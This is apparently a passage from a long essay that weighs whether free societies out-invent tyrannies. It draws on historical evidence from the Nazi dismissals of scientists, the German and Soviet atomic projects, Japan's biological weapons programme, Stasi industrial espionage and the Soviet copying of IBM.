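Harmful aims that are popular are a bigger problem for the premise, because leaders who pursue them have few critics to silence. In October 1914, as Iaria and colleagues recount, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, publicly supported their army's killing of Belgian civilians and destruction of the city of Leuven. Fritz Haber led the German effort to develop poison gas, with a team that included seven other past or future Nobel laureates. They could support the war and still tell each other when an experiment had gone wrong. The French and the Americans also recruited leading chemists to work on chemical weapons.

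So the premise is most plausible for unpopular rulers and for groups whose beliefs would not hold up to criticism, and much less plausible for a country whose people largely agree with what their government is doing.

### Trust, talent and secrecy

Trust is another reason good actors might learn faster. No scientist can check more than a tiny part of science, so everyone relies on other people's judgement. Polanyi described chains of specialists whose areas overlap. Each can judge the neighbouring fields, so scientists maintain common standards from astronomy to medicine, although nobody understands the whole. This works only if scientists say what they really think of their neighbours' work. They are less likely to do so where a bad review can ruin a colleague's life, or where the colleague has powerful friends.

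Open societies may also attract and use more talent. Merton argued that excluding people for any reason except lack of ability holds back knowledge. In his example, the Royal Society was reluctant to admit John Graunt, a tradesman who did pioneering work on population statistics, and Charles II told it to admit any more such tradesmen it could find. The example is weak support for democracy, because the king was more open-minded than the scientists. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best researchers, which helped its rivals, but other dictatorships may not make the same mistake.

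Talented people also seem to gain the most from contact with each other. In Iaria and colleagues' data, scientists who had published more than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the others. The less productive scientists lost a larger share of their pre-war output, but the total knowledge a country produces depends on the absolute loss.

People who are planning an attack usually have to hide their work, so they cannot ask outsiders to find the mistakes in it. But good actors also work in secret when they build weapons. Deutsch told Walker that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to be secret because the weapon would not have been effective if everybody had it. Polanyi deliberately left industrial and government laboratories out of his account of science. The advantage of openness is therefore likely to be smallest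 in weapons research, where a lead over an enemy matters most.

### What bad actors may do better

Polanyi objected to central planning on the grounds that nobody knows where the next important discovery will come from. On a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of any technical use for relativity when asked. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded, and Polanyi regarded it as an application of Einstein's equation relating mass and energy.

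Polanyi was equally pleased when an attempt to plan British science failed. In 1945 the body that funded universities asked the Royal Society to identify neglected subjects. A year later the Society sent the universities a letter that singled out seven recommendations. Polanyi had helped compile the chemistry list, which called for a strong school of analytical chemistry. But nobody at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry, ever raised the recommendation with him.

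These stories show that planners are bad at guessing which subjects will matter, but not that they are bad at reaching a known target. The bomb in the BBC story came from a huge, centrally directed project. If everyone helping with the jigsaw can see the picture on the box, a director can sensibly tell some of them to do the sky. A dictator who can move money and people quickly may do well on problems that other scientists have already defined, even if he is hopeless at finding new ones.

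Good actors also choose not to do some research. Pinker told Walker that experiments to make dangerous viruses more infectious or deadly may do more harm than the knowledge is worth, and Deutsch accepted that there could be a case for a moratorium on them. Merton cites a 1936 letter to *Nature* in which twenty-two Cambridge scientists urged a programme for separating science from warfare, three years before Britain went to war with Germany. The boycott of German science after the First World War was also partly a moral protest, and it prolonged an isolation that harmed Allied scientists as well.

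Deliberation can save time overall, because people who stop to argue about an experiment may notice that it will not work. But refusing to study a subject corrects no errors in it. Good actors could lead in knowledge as a whole and still fall behind in the few subjects they decide not to study.

Open societies also suppress ideas for worse reasons. Deutsch complained to Walker that the way institutions now fund and promote scientists suppresses fundamental discoveries. He thinks people knew enough physics and computer science to invent quantum computing decades before anyone considered it in the 1980s. Pinker objected to journal guidelines that discourage findings unflattering to some group of people. Issues in Science and Technology says staff at the US National Institutes of Health were alarmed after the government cancelled grants for including terms related to race, gender or sexual orientation,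 even though the grants had passed expert review. If free criticism speeds up discovery, these restrictions slow it in open societies too. The argument requires only that closed societies restrict more, but each new restriction in an open society narrows the gap.

### The brilliant villain

Everything so far has been about groups. Whether one person with harmful aims can be as inventive as anybody else depends on whether moral and factual progress go together. Deutsch and Pinker disagreed about this in their conversation with Walker. They were discussing whether an intelligent machine would mind being a slave, but their arguments also apply to people.

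Pinker followed the philosopher David Hume in holding that what someone wants is independent of how intelligent they are. A goal in this sense is a state that a system works to bring about, so even a thermostat has one. A far cleverer system could find endlessly creative ways to reach its goal without ever questioning it.

Deutsch replied that a creative system cannot be obedient, and that "goals are a matter of morality". Someone who wanted to generate electricity in 1900 had to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy. Deutsch argued that this choice requires values, and that people who cannot change their values will eventually stop making progress. In his essay, he calls objectives "ideas like any others", which people create and improve as they search.

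The inventor in the electricity example may change his mind about steam, but he wants electricity throughout, so the example is not enough to support Deutsch's argument. Deutsch also needs to claim that nobody can protect one aim from criticism without damaging the rest of their thinking. He could defend this by saying that people who refuse to question an aim must avoid any line of thought that might undermine it, and they cannot know in advance which lines those are. This would explain why Deutsch writes that forcing someone's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes them worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

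On this view, a brilliant villain who protects his aim from criticism will get stuck when something unexpected happens, but if he lets himself criticise it, he may stop being a villain. We should therefore expect him to do worst in long, original projects, such as inventing a new kind of weapon. He could still be very dangerous with a weapon that someone else invented, and Deutsch says in the same essay that weapons in the hands of civilisation's enemies are the source of all existential dangers from the growth of knowledge.

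However, Deutsch also observes in the essay that programmers have improved chess programs by restricting their search to an ever narrower set of promising moves, and he thinks this is a good approach when the goal and the constraints are fixed. A villain with a well-defined problem might benefit from single-mindedness for the same reason.

If Pinker is right, the villain has no such handicap and may be as creative as the best scientists. Our safety then depends on external factors, such as whether he needs collaborators, whether they will help him, and how many people are working to stop him.

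Haber is a difficult case for Deutsch. Before the war he found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which made cheap fertiliser possible and now helps to feed billions of people. Then he developed poison gas. He was hardly a monomaniac, and his patriotism may have stopped him from questioning the war, but it does not seem to have damaged his chemistry. Deutsch writes that "mere cruelty" could not have held prehistoric societies back as effectively as training people to dread anything new. By that reasoning, a cruel person who is still curious should be able to make discoveries.

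A weaker link between moral and factual progress is easier to defend. A society that lets people criticise its theories will probably let them criticise its cruelties too, so over a few centuries both its knowledge and its morals may improve. That is compatible with Pinker's view of individuals. Deutsch also told Walker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, which would mean at most about 80 people in a world of eight billion. If so, brilliant villains should be rare, but we have much less reason to expect them to make discoveries slowly.

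## The Second World War

People on both sides of the argument cite the Second World War more than any other case. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists and lost the war. But it flew the first jet aircraft and built the first ballistic missile, and its chemists discovered weapons that the Allies did not know about.

Germany and Japan were bad actors by all three definitions, but whether the winners were good actors depends heavily on the definition. The Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against Germany, was a closed society that had divided Poland with Hitler in 1939. We therefore cannot use the outcome of the war to determine whether good actors learn faster. We have to look at what each country discovered and why.

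### The scientists Germany dismissed

On 7 April 1933, about two months after Hitler took power, his government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. Until 1935, the law exempted people who had held their posts since 1914 or fought at the front. Fritz Haber could have stayed under this exemption but left anyway.

According to a 1937 count, the universities lost 1,111 of their 7,266 researchers, or about 15%, in 1933 and 1934. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) reports that they dismissed 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians. Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were among those dismissed.

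Germany had dominated these fields. Between 1910 and 1940, 27% of Nobel laureates in physics and 42% of those in chemistry worked at German universities. A commenter on *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* argued that any Nazi lead in technology came from science done before the Nazis took power, and these figures make that plausible.

To test whether the scientists who stayed became less productive, Waldinger compared departments that lost several people with departments that lost nobody, using the publications of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. The number and quality of lost colleagues made no measurable difference to a scientist's output, even when they worked in the same specialism. Only the loss of co-authors reduced it. In the 2008 draft, losing an average co-author cut a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and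 16.5% in chemistry, and only if the two had written together in the previous four years. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), reports that even very good scientists did not affect the productivity of the people around them.

This seems to conflict with the finding that scientists suffered badly when the First World War cut them off from foreign research, but scientists may need access to the world's best work more than they need to work alongside the people who produce it. A physicist in Göttingen could still read Einstein's papers after Einstein had moved to Princeton.

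Another limitation is that the study compares German departments with each other, so it would not show an effect if the regime made all of them equally timid. Waldinger says historians see little sign of this in physics, where the "German Physics" movement, which tried to make the subject fit Nazi ideology, never had much influence. Economics, history and psychology suffered far more from ideology.

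The dismissals may still have done substantial harm. Suppose a department of ten scientists publishes 20 papers a year, two each, and the government dismisses two of the scientists. The other eight publish as much as before, so a study of them finds no effect, but the department now publishes 16 papers a year. If it hires two replacements who write one paper each, its output rises to 18. The remaining loss may persist, because the replacements may stay for thirty years and help to choose their successors.

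Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists seems to have damaged its research. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Most of the lasting damage came from hiring weaker scientists afterwards. In mathematics, a fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors also lowered a doctoral student's chance of becoming a full professor by about 10 percentage points.

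So Germany slowed its own science, mainly by removing good scientists and failing to replace them. This supports the speed claim less than it first appears to, because the theory in the previous section was that bad actors make everyone think worse by stifling criticism. A dictatorship that kept its talented scientists would have avoided most of the loss that Waldinger measured.

### What the émigrés added elsewhere

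The dismissals also sent scientists to Germany's enemies, which could have sped up their research relative to Germany's. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, tested this in chemistry, where patents are a fairly good record of invention. They could not test it for the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, because that work was mostly secret and rarely patented.

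Of 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. Moser and colleagues compared 60 fields of American chemical patents in which these émigrés had patents with 106 in which other German chemists had patents but the émigrés did not. Using the same method as the study of the First World War, they found that patenting by American inventors rose 31% more after 1933 in the émigrés' fields than in the others.

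The émigrés might have gone into fields that were already about to boom. To check, the economists looked at the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, including those who never reached America. The chemists could not have chosen those fields with the American job market in mind. This method gave a larger increase of 71%. The estimates fell most when the economists allowed for trends already under way in each field, so the true effect may be smaller than either figure.

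The increase came from people new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. The Americans already working in these fields did not become more productive. This fits Waldinger's results in Germany, where established scientists did not depend much on their colleagues but students did.

America was not especially welcoming. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. American universities accepted biochemists but were reluctant to take organic chemists, and in 1940 Washington tightened its visa rules to keep out enemy agents. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they knew people who had left early. As many chemists found work in Britain as in the United States, and five went to Turkey,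 which was then a one-party state.

On LessWrong, the sceptic suggested that the Nazis would probably have won if they had postponed their persecutions until after the war. A commenter replied that this was Deutsch's point, since persecuting people is what bad guys do. The reply fits the Nazis, whose antisemitism was central to their politics. It also fits Mussolini's Italy, which lost Enrico Fermi after passing racial laws in 1938. But Imperial Japan, which also set out to conquer its neighbours, had no comparable purge.

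The same commenter's list of free-thinking scientists who fled is slightly misleading. Von Neumann had been teaching at Princeton since 1930, although he still had a post in Berlin. Erwin Schrödinger was not Jewish and left because he disliked the regime. His case supports the speed claim better than the others, because it shows that a tyranny can lose people it would have been happy to keep.

### Who was ahead in each field

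| Field | Who led | How far behind the other side was |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic research | Germany discovered fission in 1938; the United States built the bomb in 1945 | Germany never had a working reactor |
| Radar | About even in 1939, then the Allies | Germany learned of the key British device in 1943, from a crashed bomber |
| Codebreaking | The Allies, though Germany also read important codes | Germany never accepted that the Allies had broken Enigma, its main cipher machine |
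| Penicillin | The Allies | Germany made only small amounts |
| Ballistic missiles | Germany | The Allies had none during the war |
| Jet aircraft | Germany | Less than two years at the first flight, and weeks by the time jets entered service |
| Nerve agents | Germany, from 1936 | The Allies found out in 1945 |

The sceptic originally claimed that the Nazis "in many ways" had much better technology. That is true of the last three rows and false of the first four. But counting rows is not a good test, because some of these leads provide little evidence about openness.

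The Allied advantage in radar was in cooperation between scientists, officers and governments. In 1940 two physicists in Birmingham built a powerful version of the cavity magnetron, a device that made radar more precise and sets small enough to fit in an aircraft. Soviet and Japanese engineers had already built similar devices, and the Soviet team published its design, but Britain and the United States gained more from the invention because they put it to use quickly. The British gave it to the Americans that autumn, before the United States had entered the war, and a new laboratory in Massachusetts used it to develop dozens of kinds of radar. Germany's early sets were at least as good as Britain's, but in 1940 Britain was better at getting radar reports to fighter pilots in time.

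Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932, when Poland had an authoritarian government. They gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. During the war the German navy repeatedly suspected a leak, investigated, and wrongly concluded that Enigma was safe. This failure of error correction had very serious results, but the British navy made a similar mistake. For much of 1942 and early 1943, German codebreakers were reading the cipher that the British navy used for Atlantic convoys.

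Penicillin fits the speed claim better. Ernst Chain, who had left Berlin in 1933, helped lead the Oxford team that showed in 1940 that penicillin cured infected mice. The team published the result in a medical journal that German doctors could read, so Germany had the basic knowledge. But it lacked the American companies that learned to make the drug in bulk. It also already had the sulfa drugs, another German discovery, which may have made penicillin seem less urgent.

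Germany's technological leads also need explaining. The V-2 rocket was impressive engineering but a poor weapon. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that it cost 2 billion marks and that some 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers worked on it, a third of whom died. The rockets were too inaccurate to hit much smaller than a city, and more people died making them than in the attacks. Critics inside a freer government might have stopped the programme, but its engineers solved problems that nobody else had.

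German jet engines wore out after a few hours of flight, partly because Germany was short of the metals needed for heat-resistant alloys. A German chemist discovered the first nerve agent while looking for insecticides. Germany never used nerve agents in battle, partly because its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

I suggested in the previous section that dictators might do best when the target is already known. The V-2 fits that idea, but the nerve agents do not, because nobody was looking for them.

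### Why Germany did not build an atomic bomb

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. Lise Meitner, a colleague who had fled to Sweden that year, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what had happened. The German army set up a uranium project in September 1939. By the summer of 1940 its physicists knew that a bomb could in principle be made from either uranium 235 or what we now call plutonium.

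The historian Mark Walker (no relation to Deutsch's interviewer) says that the German and American projects were comparable until the summer of 1942. The Americans then built huge factories, and the Germans did not. He attributes this difference mainly to priorities. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, Germany was winning so quickly until late 1941 that it seemed not to need new weapons. When the war turned that winter, the army asked its scientists how soon they could deliver a bomb. They answered that a bomb was possible but would take enormous resources and would not be ready soon. The army decided to keep the research at laboratory scale.

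That was a sensible decision. The Americans, whose factories were not being bombed, did not test their first bomb until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. A slower German programme would have finished too late to help Hitler.

Germany could have afforded a large nuclear project, because it paid for the V-2, which cost about 2 billion marks. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars, or about 5 billion marks, but the American economy was about 2.3 times as large as Germany's. Popp and colleagues therefore conclude that the V-2 and the Manhattan Project were about an equal burden. Germany's whole nuclear budget was about 10 million marks, or half of 1% of the cost of the V-2. Popp and colleagues think that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if a determined effort had begun by the middle of 1940.

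Popp and colleagues disagree with Walker about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker has written that the scientists did try, if trying means working as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function. A German army report of February 1942 drew on 140 secret papers but contained no serious work on the physics of an explosive. In Britain, Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, had worked out how a bomb would function in a few days in the spring of 1940, without anyone asking them to. The German army never had an equivalent of their memorandum, which gave the British government a basis for a decision.

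I think this is the best evidence that ideology mattered. Frisch and Peierls had studied under many of the same teachers as the German physicists, and they were in Birmingham because of Nazi racial policy. The evidence is not conclusive, since Popp and colleagues believe the physicists who stayed in Germany could easily have done the same work. They speculate that some of those physicists kept their distance from a brutal regime, but admit that we will never know.

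The German scientists' own explanations are hard to trust. In the summer of 1945 the Allies held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Some of what they said on hearing about Hiroshima supports the speed claim. In the extracts published by the American Institute of Physics as *Farm Hall Transcripts*, the young physicist Horst Korsching said that the Americans were capable of "real cooperation on a tremendous scale", and that this would have been impossible in Germany because everyone dismissed everyone else's work. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project, shouted at Korsching not to contradict him. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of the ten, said that the state trusted scientists so little that it would have been hard to get a bomb programme approved even if they had wanted one.

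But Nazi Germany also gave its rocket engineers a fortune. HistoryNet raises this in response to the idea that rival bureaucracies prevented a German bomb. They did get in the way, yet Wernher von Braun won them over. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who later recalled of the bomb effort that "the physicists themselves didn't want to put much into it".

Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker offered his colleagues a more flattering explanation, that they had not built the bomb because, on principle, they had not wanted to. If this were true, it would suggest another advantage for good actors, that decent people refuse to help bad ones. Hahn said at once that he didn't believe it. Walker recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that Erich Bagge called it absurd for Weizsäcker to speak for all of them. A longer extract from German History in Documents and Images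 shows that Weizsäcker himself admitted they would not have succeeded during the war at the rate they were going. *Bomb Apologetics*, in *Physics Today*, called the moral explanation "self-serving", and Walker also rejects the idea that the physicists were resisting Hitler.

Walker also dismisses the popular story that a mistaken measurement of graphite ruined the German reactor. The physicists used heavy water because a plant in occupied Norway could supply it cheaply. They depended on that plant until the Norwegian resistance and Allied bombers stopped production.

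The physicist Cameron Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's book, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of Germany's failure to build a bomb. I think low priority mattered most. If so, the failure is weak evidence that Germany learned slowly, because for most of the war it was hardly trying to learn how to build one. The stronger evidence is that nobody in Germany wrote or asked for such a memorandum, though it would have taken few resources.

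### Japan's biological weapons

Japan is a stronger counterexample to the idea that cruelty makes people stupid. The army surgeon Ishii Shirō persuaded the Japanese army to build a large biological warfare programme in occupied Manchuria. The Congressional Record (1999) describes germ factories, testing grounds, prisons for human subjects and a crematorium. The best-known part of the programme was Unit 731. Historian Tsuneishi Keiichi's *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program* documents 850 deaths among the unit's prisoners up to 1943, and the full number was probably much higher. The unit also used its weapons, most notoriously against the Chinese city of Ningbo.

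The programme produced information that other countries wanted. Edwin Hill, one of the American scientists sent to question Ishii's staff, reported in 1947 that American laboratories could not have obtained such data because of scruples about human experiments. In a report quoted by the state newspaper China Daily (2022), US officials decided that the data's value would "far outweigh the value accruing from 'war crimes' prosecution". They gave the Japanese scientists immunity in return for their knowledge. Two American memoranda that Tsuneishi found in 2005 show that the United States also paid the scientists. Christopher Reed (2023) describes cash and other rewards on a larger scale than historians had suspected.

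The quality of the science is less clear. Johnson (2021) assessed the experiments against the standards of scientific method and concluded that Ishii's unit used what it learned from them, including from the failures, in its attacks on China. It also concluded that the data met American expectations. Those expectations may have been too high, because the Americans were competing with the Soviet Union, which also wanted to question the scientists, and Ishii had good reason to exaggerate what he could offer.

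Still, this is a clear example of bad actors learning something that good actors would not let themselves learn. It is also an example of copying, because the Americans got the results without doing the experiments. Taking the results made them look less like good actors.

Deutsch told Joseph Walker that Japan already had biological weapons of mass destruction, and had the scientific knowledge to build an atomic bomb if it had spent enough. He does not claim that bad actors cannot develop such weapons. On his account, a lack of resources held Japan back.

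### How much of the victory was size?

The Allies were much bigger. The American economy alone was more than twice the size of Germany's in 1940. According to Popp and colleagues, the United States generated an average of about 270 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year from 1943 to 1945, while Germany produced about 85 billion in 1943. The Soviet Union, the British Empire and China also fought on the Allied side.

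The size of an economy is partly a result of earlier discoveries, since knowledge makes countries rich. But the United States had about 1.7 times as many people as Germany and Austria together and was only about a third richer per person, so most of its economic lead over Germany came from having more people.

The Soviet Union, a closed society like Nazi Germany, suffered most of the losses in defeating it. Nearly nine million Soviet soldiers died, compared with about 400,000 Americans, and most German military deaths happened on the Eastern Front. The Soviet Union was considerably poorer per person than Germany but built far more tanks. American trucks and food helped the Red Army a great deal, especially from 1943, but it had stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941, before much of that aid arrived.

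Allied knowledge did make a difference. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, thought that codebreaking had shortened the war by at least two years. That is a guess about how long the war would have lasted otherwise, and he had worked as a codebreaker himself. But it seems reasonable to think of Allied science's contribution in Europe in this way. Codebreaking, radar and penicillin saved time and lives in a war that the Allies would probably have won without them. The atomic bomb came too late to affect the war against Germany.

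Size also explains some of the evidence on LessWrong. One commenter cited the German army's dependence on horses, between 700,000 and 2.8 million of them, as a sign of backward technology. Both numbers are about right, since the lower one is close to the number used in the invasion of the Soviet Union and the higher one is the total for the whole war. But German engineers knew how to build trucks. Germany was short of oil, rubber and factories, so the army's dependence on horses is evidence of limited resources rather than slow learning.

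The sceptic's claim that Japan might have done very differently if "a handful of major battles" had gone the other way is also doubtful. The American economy was more than five times as large as Japan's, and the United States finished 17 large aircraft carriers of a single class before Japan surrendered. A Japanese victory at Midway in 1942 would therefore probably have lengthened the war without changing who won.

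### Do democracies win wars?

Political scientists have compared many wars because it is impossible to separate the effect of freedom from the effect of size in a single war. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won roughly three-quarters of their wars since 1815, and more than 90% of the wars they started. They argued that democracies win because elected leaders avoid wars they might lose, knowing that voters would punish them, and because soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative. They did not find that democracies won because they were richer or had better allies.

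Michael Desch objected in the same year that in many of these wars, one side was so much stronger that its form of government hardly mattered. In others, including the Second World War, democracies and dictatorships won together, and it makes little sense to credit democracy with the Red Army's victories. When he set such cases aside, he found little sign of a democratic advantage.

Alexander Downes reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data in 2009. They had left out wars that ended in a draw, and had classed countries that joined a war late as if they had started it or been its original targets. When he included the draws and put the late joiners in a separate category, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also pointed out that voters can push leaders into bad wars. Lyndon Johnson doubted that he could win in Vietnam, but he escalated the war in 1965, partly because he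 feared the political consequences of withdrawing.

I think Desch and Downes have the stronger argument, at least as it bears on the speed claim. Even if Reiter and Stam are right, their explanation is about judgement, and whether a government finds out that a war is a bad idea before starting it, rather than about faster invention.

The Second World War does support the narrower case for error correction, because Germany and Japan both chose to fight far stronger enemies. In the summer of 1941 a Japanese government institute brought together young officials and officers to simulate a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would lose. Tōjō Hideki, then the army minister, told them that real wars do not go according to plan, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

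## Copying, secrecy and concentrated effort in the Soviet bloc

The Second World War lasted only six years, and the Soviet Union, the largest closed society, finished it on the winning side. The Cold War gives a longer comparison, because the Soviet Union and its allies competed with richer and freer countries for more than forty years. They kept up in nuclear weapons and rockets, and if good actors learn faster, we need to explain how the Soviet bloc did so.

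The Soviet bloc used three methods that can help a closed society keep up without discovering more overall. It copied what others had found, put its best people and most of its money into a few projects, and hid its work so that rivals would not respond.

### The bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The device was a near copy of the plutonium bomb the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. Much of the design came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he confessed in early 1950 to spying for the Soviets since 1942.

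Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet project are fairly similar. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped it up by one to two years, as *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov put the gain at one to two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the project, thinks stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

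Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, wrote that espionage let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". In the 1990s, when former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, the scientists published the secret record. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid wrong approaches, but said it left them many questions to solve.

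Soviet physicists could solve these problems because Soviet physics was already strong. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway describes how Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out in 1941 that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. Frisch and Peierls had reached the same conclusion in Birmingham, but nobody in Germany had. Stalin's purges had killed or imprisoned many Soviet scientists a few years earlier, so tyranny alone cannot explain the German failure. Zeldovich and Khariton also had help from the open literature, since they started from a paper that Peierls had published in 1940 after wondering whether he should.

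Tyranny did slow the copying. In October 1941 a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British report that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the material from his British spies seemed too good to be true. Kurchatov did not see the report for about a year. But the German army was advancing on Moscow when the report arrived, so a more trusting government might have waited too.

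The Soviet atomic project stayed small until Hiroshima. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people for the laboratory. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin explains that the Americans had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, which slowed the Soviet project significantly. The hundred tons of uranium oxide that Khariton found in Germany in 1945 may have saved as much time as Fuchs's espionage did. Kurchatov reckoned that the oxide saved a year in building the first reactor.

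Gordin argues that Stalin could force an impoverished country to build mines and factories faster than American analysts thought possible, but that terror could not speed up the physics. This fits the idea that dictators do best when the goal is already known, since after Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb would work.

### What stolen information did for East Germany

The best measurement of the value of copying comes from East Germany. The Stasi, its secret police, kept a database of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to test whether the spying helped the economy. A working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. The two economists used keywords attached to the items to match most of them to 16 industrial sectors.

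They then looked at each sector's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

change in the West's lead over three years = β × (stolen items ÷ East German output) + controls + sector effect + year effect + error

The controls include the initial lead and each side's patent applications. If spying helped, β should be negative, and it was. In the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information cut the West's lead by 6.9 percentage points.

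The Stasi might have spied hardest in sectors that were going to catch up anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson used only the variation in information from informants already active in 1970, who could not have been responding to later plans. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects. They then compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that did not receive the stolen information, and found no similar pattern.

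The published article estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to the West's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper puts West German productivity in 1989 at almost three times the East's. On those figures, spying raised East German productivity from about 30% of the Western level to about 35%.

Most of the benefit came from a few items. The 2.8% of graded items that Stasi evaluators rated "very valuable" had by far the largest effect, but items with low ratings also seemed to help, so the grades may not have been very reliable. Espionage did much more for sectors already close to the Western level, presumably because their engineers understood what they had received. Electronics received more stolen information than any other sector, but the West's lead there still grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. Without the spying, it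 would have reached an estimated 562%.

Sectors that received more stolen information also applied for fewer patents afterwards. This may be partly because engineers cannot patent a copy, but it also suggests that spying displaced original research. The working paper's simulations imply that without the spying, extra research at home would have made up about a quarter of the loss. Meyersson, in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

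Historians have been less impressed than the economists. Kristie Macrakis argued from the Stasi's files that its high-tech spying ultimately failed because the secrecy it required clashed with the openness that research needs. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* uses the career of one of East Germany's most capable spies to question the Stasi's success and economic relevance. These views can be reconciled with the economists', because spying is cheap compared with research, and a programme that wastes most of its effort can still pay for itself if a handful of documents are valuable enough. The Soviet Union probably gained less from each stolen document than East Germany, whose spies shared a language with their targets and could cross an open border until 1961.

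### Copying IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy the System/360, a family of computers that the American company IBM had announced in 1964. The System/360 was attractive because all its machines could run the same programs, while Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with each other. A copy would also run the large library of software already available in the West.

The Soviet Union had its own capable computer designers. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow had recently finished the BESM-6, one of the fastest computers in Europe. *RYAD*, a forum post named after the Soviet series, calls the decision to copy IBM "a tremendous blow" to these engineers, who now had to try to catch up with IBM using electronic components that were years behind.

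According to TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing*, the Soviet bloc began copying IBM's System/360 in 1968 and produced its first machines in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered the first original. By then IBM was already selling the next generation. The Soviets had hoped to save time and money but were at least three years behind schedule, according to a declassified American intelligence summary, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*. The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) reports a plan to build 35,000 machines across the bloc by 1980, but the bloc made more than 15,000 over the whole life of the series.

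The Soviets had some reason to copy IBM's design. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, described the resulting machines as backward by Western standards but of considerable economic importance. If the Soviets had kept their own designs, they would still have had poor components and incompatible software. But by copying IBM they gave up the chance to find a better design, and they could never get ahead of IBM.

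### Rockets and prison laboratories

The Soviet Union did get ahead in space. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 and put the first person into orbit in April 1961. Its rocket engineers had started by copying the German V-2, but by 1957 they had built a much larger rocket of their own, designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America.

Sputnik shows what a poor country can do if its rulers care enough about one goal. It is weaker evidence that the Soviets were learning faster, because the Americans put their own satellite into orbit less than four months later and could probably have done so first. In September 1956 the US Army tested a rocket that might have reached orbit if its top stage had carried fuel, but the US government had given the satellite project to the navy.

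Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet programme, had been a prisoner. The secret police arrested him in 1938, tortured him and sent him to a gold mine in Siberia, where he nearly died. They later moved him to a prison laboratory, where captive engineers designed military equipment. Andrei Tupolev was also a prisoner when he designed one of the best Soviet bombers of the war. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the police also arrested microbiologists to use their expertise cheaply, and that some willingly kept working at the same institutions after their release.

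So people can do inventive work without freedom, at least on problems that someone else has chosen. But these engineers had learned their trade before their arrest, and the same purges killed people who might have achieved as much. The police shot the director and the chief engineer of Korolev's rocket institute in 1938.

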